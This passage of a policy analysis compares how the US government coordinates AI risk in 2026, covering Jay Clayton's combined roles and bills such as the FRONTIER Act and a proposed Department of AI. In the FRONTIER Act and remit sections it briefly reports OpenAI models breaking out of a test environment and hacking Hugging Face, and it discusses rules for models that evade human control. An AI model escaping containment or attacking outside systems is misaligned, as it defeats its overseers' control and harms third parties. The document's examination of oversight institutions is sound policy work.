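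The warning has some force because each leader has some line authority from another job. The FTC has often treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so Ferguson might be able to enforce parts of a "morally binding" accord if its promises are specific enough. Michael influences what the Pentagon buys, and Clayton determines the intelligence agencies' combined budget. Together they can put more pressure on a company than Sacks could, though each would be acting as head of an agency, under that agency's laws.

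The group is less well equipped to settle disputes inside the government. None of its four leaders comes from Commerce, which tests models and controls exports, or from Homeland Security, which would warn the utilities in the grid case. Clayton is not a neutral chair for that dispute, because he oversees the intelligence community, which includes NSA. Michael works for the defense secretary, who also oversees NSA. CISA would have to argue its case before two leaders with ties to NSA, and outsiders cannot tell whether the charter lets anyone appeal.

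The deadline is the group's most promising feature. Koskinen's experience suggests that a deadline works best with a public count of finished work, and the group has announced no such count. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the group's task is to analyse AI's risks and opportunities and report on them, so it can meet the deadline even if no agency has changed its plans.

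### Stephen Miller and the "void"

The Super Intelligence Force originally reported to Trump and Wiles. On 6 November, three weeks after the force adopted its charter and days after Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump replaced Wiles as chief of staff with Stephen Miller, his deputy chief of staff for policy. Miller started on 9 November. He is best known for his hard line on immigration. In *Stephen Miller's 6 key priorities as White House chief of staff*, Stanton (2026) expected immigration to remain a leading concern for him, along with managing a Democratic-controlled Congress.

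The group kept its formal reporting line, which now leads to Miller, but Wiles's own work as coordinator was harder to hand over. It seems to have depended on her relationships with people such as Bessent and on the agencies' habit of bringing AI disputes to her, neither of which her successor inherits. In its headline, The Information called the result a "void" in AI and cyber policy.

Miller may fill it himself. He had spent almost two years in charge of policy at the White House, so he knows how decisions are made there better than most new chiefs of staff would. Hindustan Times' *Inside Stephen Miller’s frenetic first week as White House chief of staff* (2026) reports that he was already moving to reshape how the administration makes policy. Soon afterwards, he reportedly pushed for Cairncross's removal (Matishak). This suggests Miller has influence over who holds the posts, but he hasn't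 yet shown whether he wants to settle disputes over AI as Wiles did.

The White House first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting cyber director, but changed the plan within days. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump will nominate her for the permanent job and that Clayton will run the office until the Senate confirms her, with Davies as his senior adviser. A White House official said strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act may also have contributed to the change, because it generally bars a nominee from serving as acting head of the same office.

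Clayton therefore holds three positions that bear on AI risk, and no earlier AI coordinator has had as much formal power. The intelligence post gives him control over funding, and the cyber post gives him legal duties and a staff inside the Executive Office of the President. As head of the Super Intelligence Force, he reports to the president on AI. For now, the working group on the company accord has one leader instead of two.

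This removes some of the rivalry that hurt Cairncross, because NSA and ONCD now both report at least partly to Clayton when they disagree about a model. The arrangement also removes a check, because ONCD was supposed to give the president a view of cybersecurity independent of the intelligence agencies. Congress wrote a similar separation into the 2004 law on the director of national intelligence, which keeps that post outside the Executive Office of the President. Clayton's temporary role inside that office may be lawful, but it weakens that separation.

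He also has less time for each job. On 22 November he appeared on three television programmes to explain the recent technology outages. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026), a former CISA official said the changes could give Clayton more influence over federal cybersecurity. A former senior cyber official said constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Both may be right, since Clayton can have more authority while the offices below him have trouble using it. In late November CISA, ONCD and CAISSI all had acting heads, and the nominee for CISA faced opposition from senators of both parties.

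A senior official told Sabin that Clayton intends to give up the cyber job once the Senate confirms Davies. The government would then again have separate coordinators for AI and cybersecurity, and both could claim responsibility for the next case like Mythos.

### Influence in which direction?

Sacks may have influenced presidential decisions on AI more than anyone else on this list. He used that influence to keep regulation light, so most people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would have preferred him to fail. But he did well by most of the tests that apply to coordinators, since he shaped the president's choices and colleagues continued his work after he left.

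They may be wrong about the effect of his advice. If tighter rules had let Chinese companies overtake American ones, a government that Washington cannot influence could have ended up with more dangerous models. Sacks's 2025 plan also addressed risk by directing CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security dangers and calling for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. Whether his approach made a disaster more or less likely depends on how dangerous the models are and how fast China would have caught up, neither of which can be determined by studying White House organisation.

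A powerful AI coordinator might not share the concerns of the people who want one, though they often seem to imagine one who does. Suppose Congress had created such a post in 2024, with the power to clear every executive order on AI and to object to agencies' budgets. Trump could have given the job to Sacks, subject to Senate confirmation if the law required it. Sacks could then have stopped the May order while it was still a draft, instead of calling the president hours before the signing ceremony. He could also have told OMB that CAISI's budget request was too large. The law would have constrained him only through duties he had to perform whatever his opinions, such as sending every alarming test result to Congress.

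## Proposed AI leadership posts compared

Congress can set the official's duties and decide what the official may forbid, but it can't make a president appoint someone who worries about AI risk. Most of the detailed proposals would put the official in the Commerce Department, although most people who have coordinated AI policy since 2023 worked in the White House.

### White House posts

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wanted the leading post to be close to the president. Its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, part of the 2021 final report, argued that "AI strategy starts in the White House" and called for a Technology Competitiveness Council to do for technology what the National Security Council had done for security after 1945. The vice president would chair the council, and a new assistant to the president would run it day to day,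 according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report*. HSToday reported that the council would weigh security, economic and scientific considerations together, write a technology strategy and oversee how agencies carried it out.

This proposal would have given the coordinator high rank and a broad remit, but its purpose was to win a technological competition, and limiting AI's dangers was only part of that. No president created the council. Joe Biden's AI Council of 2023 came closest, though a deputy chief of staff chaired it and it mainly tracked tasks from one executive order.

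Nobody seems to have introduced a bill in 2026 to create a new AI office in the Executive Office of the President. The Federation of American Scientists' plan comes close, since it would by law make the head of an enlarged testing centre the president's principal adviser on AI risk. Drafters have some reason to hesitate, because presidents left the statutory post on weapons of mass destruction empty and let the pandemic office decline.

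There is also no published plan for a deputy national security adviser for AI, perhaps because a president could appoint one immediately without legislation. Anne Neuberger's experience suggests that such an official could chair meetings and start work at once. But the official would reach the president through the national security adviser, would have no say over budgets, and could lose the job in the next reorganisation, as Rob Joyce did.

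No one appears to have proposed a permanent successor to the Super Intelligence Force yet, though its own study could do so in February 2027. *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* (Gold, 2026) interpreted Donald Trump's September announcement that he would appoint an AI czar as an attempt to repair the industry's poor publicity. A proposal for a permanent version would need to specify what the group can decide, which Trump's announcement didn't.

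### A stronger National Cyber Director

The main current proposals for a stronger White House official build on the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Frazier wants Congress to put the director's lead on cyber strategy and emerging cyber risks into law and to give the director more authority over agencies' cybersecurity spending. He argues that AI models will develop faster than agencies can agree on policy through the usual process. He concedes that his changes wouldn't guarantee better policy, but he thinks they would make squabbles between department heads less likely to shape the next big decision.

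The executive order that Ma and Montgomery want would be quicker, but the next president could cancel it.

Both proposals concern cybersecurity, and neither would make the director a general coordinator for AI. A model that helps someone design a pathogen would fall outside the director's remit unless Congress widened it and paid for biologists.

### The 2024 safety review office

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary. Senator Angus King's office compared the proposed reviews to those of the committee that vets foreign takeovers of American companies (*King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*).

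The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The under secretary would estimate how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model. A company would then run an official evaluation to measure how much its model added to that danger, and submit the results before releasing the model. The under secretary could review the model for up to 90 days and forbid its release if the safeguards were too weak. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could go to prison for up to ten years.

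These powers would have given the under secretary line authority over companies, which a White House adviser lacks. The bill would also have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, and would have required eight agencies, including NSA and CISA, to each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. It authorised $50 million, five times CAISI's yearly appropriation. The under secretary had to have experience in national security but did not need any in AI, though the staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

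The office could not have required tests for any other kind of risk, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It would have had to study new risks at least every two years, but those studies would not have let it block a release. The bill also defined a covered model as one that is "accessible to users in the United States", so a company might have argued that an unreleased model wasn't covered, even though the bill was meant to have models reviewed before release. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

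### CAISI in law

Other lawmakers tried that year to put the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, into law. Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the House and Senate bills. The House bill made the under secretary who runs NIST responsible for setting up the institute. The Senate bill gave the task to "the Director" without specifying which director, and another section used the same word for the head of the National Science Foundation. Neither bill became law.

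In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a much more ambitious version, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The commerce secretary would appoint CAISI's director, who would have 27 duties, including testing foreign models and listing occupations that need training. The centre would receive $100 million a year for three years, collect fees from large developers, and could pay experts as much as the vice president earns.

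One sentence in the draft would have done more for coordination than most of those duties. It would have required the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and let the director send assessments directly to the NSC and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the grid case, CAISI's findings would then reach the NSC staff without first going through the commerce secretary. But being included in the official process wouldn't help when someone talks the president out of an order by phone, as David Sacks reportedly did in May 2026.

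The section on the centre would have expired after three years. An expiry date makes Congress check whether an office works, but an engineer who joined in the second year could have counted on the job for only about a year. According to Transformer, the draft stalled mainly because it would have overridden more state AI laws than most Democrats could accept, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

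A smaller bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has gone further through Congress. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June with three other Republicans and a Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would establish CAISI by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032.

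In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, the committee's Republican chairman said the funding should perhaps rise even more than his colleagues had proposed in amendments. Transformer explains that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million, which is less than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and make the centre harder to abolish, but agencies could ignore the centre's findings as easily as they do now.

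### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would move the regulatory work from CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes how the system would work.

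The under secretary would write the rules, collect reports of dangerous incidents and license private auditors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to keep an auditor with access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. A 90-day order could be renewed only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

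Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the under secretary would know most about a dangerous model, but the secretary would decide whether to stop it. That may be sensible, because halting the work of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a decision for someone with political standing. But the under secretary would have little political standing. The bill creates the post in one line of its definitions, which adds that the holder "shall be appointed by the Secretary".

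*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this omission in detail. The bill provides no funding, no special power to hire experts and very little power to charge fees. Yet the under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules. The bill doesn't mention CAISI, so CAISI's existing experts would have no formal role in the work. The post acknowledges that the sponsors could fix much of this in a later version. They would be wise to do so, because ONCD began with a much fuller statute and still lost months waiting for money.

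The under secretary could also raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If a developer learned to train an equally dangerous model with half as many operations, the under secretary would have to ask Congress to cover it.

The bill has kept changing since its introduction. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

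### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most powerful body in September 2026. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of scientific advisers, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to submit their plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until the department writes its rules. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and employees of several AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

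Presidents have weakened other statutory posts by leaving them empty, and the pause would solve that problem. George W. Bush lost nothing by leaving the post on weapons of mass destruction unfilled, but under this bill AI companies couldn't proceed if a president didn't staff the department. A president who disliked the law could still appoint someone who approved everything.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in a way that would cause problems immediately. The definition includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and lawyers could argue that some models already on sale meet that test. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach".

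### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Reporting line | Legal basis | Say over budgets | Staff and money | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger National Cyber Director | President | Existing statute with new powers; Senate confirms | Oversight of agencies' cyber spending | 85 posts, plus more experts | Leads cyber strategy and response, aligns regulations |
| Under secretary for AI safety, 2024 | Commerce secretary | Statute; Senate confirms | Own office only | Up to 50 special hires, at least eight detailees, $50 million | Can forbid a model's release |
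| CAISI in the June 2026 draft | Commerce secretary | Statute for three years; secretary appoints | Own office only | $100 million a year, high pay | A seat in White House meetings on AI |
| CAISI in the House committee's bill | NIST, pending a study | Statute | Own office only | $20 million a year | None over agencies or companies |
| Under secretary for AI security, FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Statute; secretary appoints | Own office only | None specified | Writes rules and licenses auditors; only the secretary can halt a model |
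| Department of AI | President | Statute | Own department only | Not settled, apart from an advisory board | Approves models before release |

The AI-specific proposals focus on controlling companies and do little to coordinate the government. None would let the official it creates review other agencies' spending on AI risk. This focus is understandable because Congress is responding to frightening models rather than to disputes between NSA and CISA, but those disputes would continue under any of these bills.

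### The grid case under three proposals

In the grid case, CISA and NSA disagree on day 10 about warning utilities. On day 30, NSA wants to delay giving the model to trusted partners, while Commerce sides with the company.

The 2024 bill would have dealt best with the thirtieth day. It treated giving outsiders access to a model as releasing it, so the company would have had to notify the under secretary, who could have taken the NSA's advice and forbidden the access. But the text didn't clearly require the company to wait during the 90-day review, so the regulations would have had to add that requirement. The company could also have asked for a second review and then appealed to the commerce secretary, each with its own 90-day limit. The dispute might have lasted about nine months and ended with a decision by a secretary who already agreed with the company.

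The under secretary could have done little on the tenth day. The bill put her in charge of interagency work to implement its requirements, which did not include warning utilities. CISA and NSA would still have needed someone above both to settle the matter.

The FRONTIER Act would probably reveal the danger earlier, because large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. State attorneys general could sign up to receive these reports, so a state official might learn of the danger before the local utility did. But the bill doesn't specify who may warn the utilities, so the dispute would stall on the tenth day under this bill too.

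On the thirtieth day the decision would belong to the commerce secretary. NSA would have to persuade him that the risk was imminent, even though the company still controlled the model, and that an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage to property. A long blackout might well cause that many deaths or serious injuries, but much of its economic cost would be lost business, which may not count as damage to property. If the secretary refused, NSA would have to ask the president to overrule him, because the bill makes the secretary's orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on these grounds.

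A National Cyber Director with Frazier's powers would do better on the tenth day. The director would lead the response to an emerging cyber risk, and so would have a strong claim to call the meeting and write the warning. But NSA would still control its classified evidence, and existing law leaves every agency head's authority unchanged. If NSA refused to release the two sentences that utilities most needed, the director would have to take the dispute to the NSC, where Trump's rules don't guarantee him a seat. On the thirtieth day, the director could ask the company to wait but couldn't require it to.

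A short clause in any of these bills could fill the gap on the tenth day. It would let the coordinator decide, unless the president objected, when two agencies had disagreed for more than 24 hours about warning critical infrastructure operators. NSA could omit its sources from the warning, but not the protective steps that utilities should take. The clause would give the coordinator line authority over one narrow decision. NSA would reasonably object that a protective step can reveal what its analysts know, so the coordinator would need staff able to judge that claim.

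### Promoting AI and limiting its risks

The technology council proposed in 2021 would have considered AI's benefits and dangers together. Supporters of a single post covering both can argue that someone has to make the trade-off, and that an official who only argues for caution will soon stop being invited to meetings. If American industry slows down, less careful developers abroad could also end up with the most capable models.

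The case for two posts is that an official who both promotes AI and manages its risks tends to put promotion first. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought it was too lenient. Members of the House Science Committee have a similar worry about Commerce, whose main mission is economic growth. According to Transformer, some have considered moving CAISI from Commerce to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the Pentagon).

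The FRONTIER Act's safety standard would require auditors to judge whether a developer has reduced a model's risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. An auditor might accept a larger risk from a model expected to cure diseases, even though auditors know more about computer security than about medicine. It would be better for one official to report only how dangerous the model is, and for the commerce secretary or the president to decide whether the benefits justify the danger. They could still decide badly, but they could not conceal a high risk, because the official would have reported it separately.

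### White House or department

A department can hold powers that Congress would be unwise to give a presidential adviser. It can write binding rules, fine companies and defend its decisions in court, and its officials routinely testify before Congress. This is probably why the under secretary bills would put the post in Commerce, which also has the testing centre and export controls.

But an under secretary ranks below the head of any other department and can't summon the NSA director. A White House official can do that more easily, and can tell the president about a dispute the same afternoon. Congress could divide the work, keeping the power to restrict models in a department and having a small White House office settle disputes between agencies. The two officials might then fight over AI as Chris Inglis and Neuberger did over cybersecurity, so the law would have to specify which of them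 chairs the meetings. The June 2026 draft is a simpler compromise that guarantees Commerce's expert a seat in White House meetings, but not the role of chair.

A new department would combine cabinet rank with line authority. But it would take the longest to build and would compete with Commerce and the new companies' auditors for the same few experts.

### Broad remit or catastrophic risks only

A coordinator with a narrow remit has a clearer job and can manage with a small staff. The June 2026 draft instead listed 27 duties, including advising the president on national security, helping to detect fake images and studying how AI could combat fraud. CAISI's present staff of about 30 would provide roughly one person per duty. The director would have had to neglect some duties, and members of Congress could have complained as strongly about neglect of fraud as about neglect of pathogens.

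A broad remit gives more people a reason to defend the office and reduces the chance that a danger falls outside the law. The 2024 bill limited mandatory testing to five kinds of threat, so its office could not have required companies to test whether a model might break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did less than two years later.

The FRONTIER Act takes a middle course, covering models that evade human control as well as those that help build weapons, but only where the possible harm is very large. This seems the better way to limit the remit, since it is easier to agree on how much harm is catastrophic than to list every way a model might cause it. The drawback is that officials may lose time arguing over whether a blackout, for example, would injure 50 people. A coordinator should be able to investigate and call meetings below the threshold, even if the power to halt a model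 applies only above it.

### Senate confirmation or speed

The 2024 bill required Senate confirmation, as Congress does for the other under secretaries of commerce. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary appoint the new under secretary without it. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers, and the FRONTIER Act's deadlines are a good reason to do so. ONCD got its first confirmed director more than five months after Congress created it. If confirming the under secretary took as long, only a few weeks would remain of the 180 days for writing three sets of rules.

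But a secretary with sole power to appoint an official can normally also dismiss her alone. In 2026 CAISI lost one director after four days and another after three months. Senate confirmation didn't protect Sean Cairncross either, so its main value would be the hearing, where senators could ask a nominee how she would handle an alarming test result from a company the president likes.

Congress could have both speed and scrutiny by letting the secretary name an interim under secretary for the first year and requiring Senate confirmation after that. The law should also state what happens if the president nominates nobody. For example, the interim official could keep the power to collect reports but lose the power to waive rules. That would give a president who favours the industry a reason to nominate someone.

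### An intelligence chief as coordinator

Trump in effect chose another design when he gave the task force to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. An intelligence chief can see secret evidence about foreign attackers and has the strongest budget powers of any coordinator. But he may limit openness. The law requires him to protect intelligence sources and methods, but not to tell utilities, researchers or voters what a dangerous model can do. When it is unclear whether a finding is safe to publish, he risks more by publishing it than by keeping it secret. Companies may also tell the public less once their main contact in government works in secret.

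There is no clear public evidence so far that Clayton has suppressed a finding about AI. White House officials halted CAISI's publications in June 2026, two months before he became director of national intelligence, so a civilian coordinator can be just as secretive as an intelligence chief. Intelligence agencies can also be open when they choose. The NSA, for example, regularly publishes cybersecurity warnings with CISA. The risk of suppressed findings depends partly on who can overrule a decision to classify. A law could let the intelligence chief advise on what to withhold, while a civilian official publishes the unclassified summary and answers to Congress for it.

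### What could pass after January 2027

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September 2026, but that none had reached the House floor. Any that don't become law before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then control the committees and the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding Trump's veto takes two thirds of both houses. In September Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and Cappelletti reported that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight even from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Department of AI bill therefore has little chance before 2029, even with a Democratic majority. Cappelletti gave it long odds in the Republican Congress, where members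 couldn't agree on much milder rules.

Putting CAISI into law looks most likely. Republicans on the committee voted for it unanimously, the administration has asked for more money than the bill provides, and Democrats can present it as a first step. It could pass as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always enacts. Congress created ONCD that way in January 2021, overriding a veto that Trump had issued for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity.

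The FRONTIER Act's prospects are harder to predict. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and its drafters had the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in mind. Republicans and AI companies want this limit, and a Democratic majority will be less willing to grant it. If Democrats remove it, Trump has less reason to sign the bill.

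Democrats can do some things without his signature. Their committees can subpoena officials and ask why the government's AI testing centre isn't publishing its findings. The Senate can also delay Kirsten Davies's confirmation as National Cyber Director until the White House promises to release summaries, though such a promise would not be legally binding.

They also have reason to be cautious about creating a powerful post because Trump would choose its first holder, who could halt one company's model and spare a competitor's. Congress could reduce this problem by funding the experts and the tests immediately but delaying the power to block models until January 2029, since neither party knows who will be president then. For the two years before that, the government could identify a dangerous model but would have to rely on export controls or the company's consent to stop its release.
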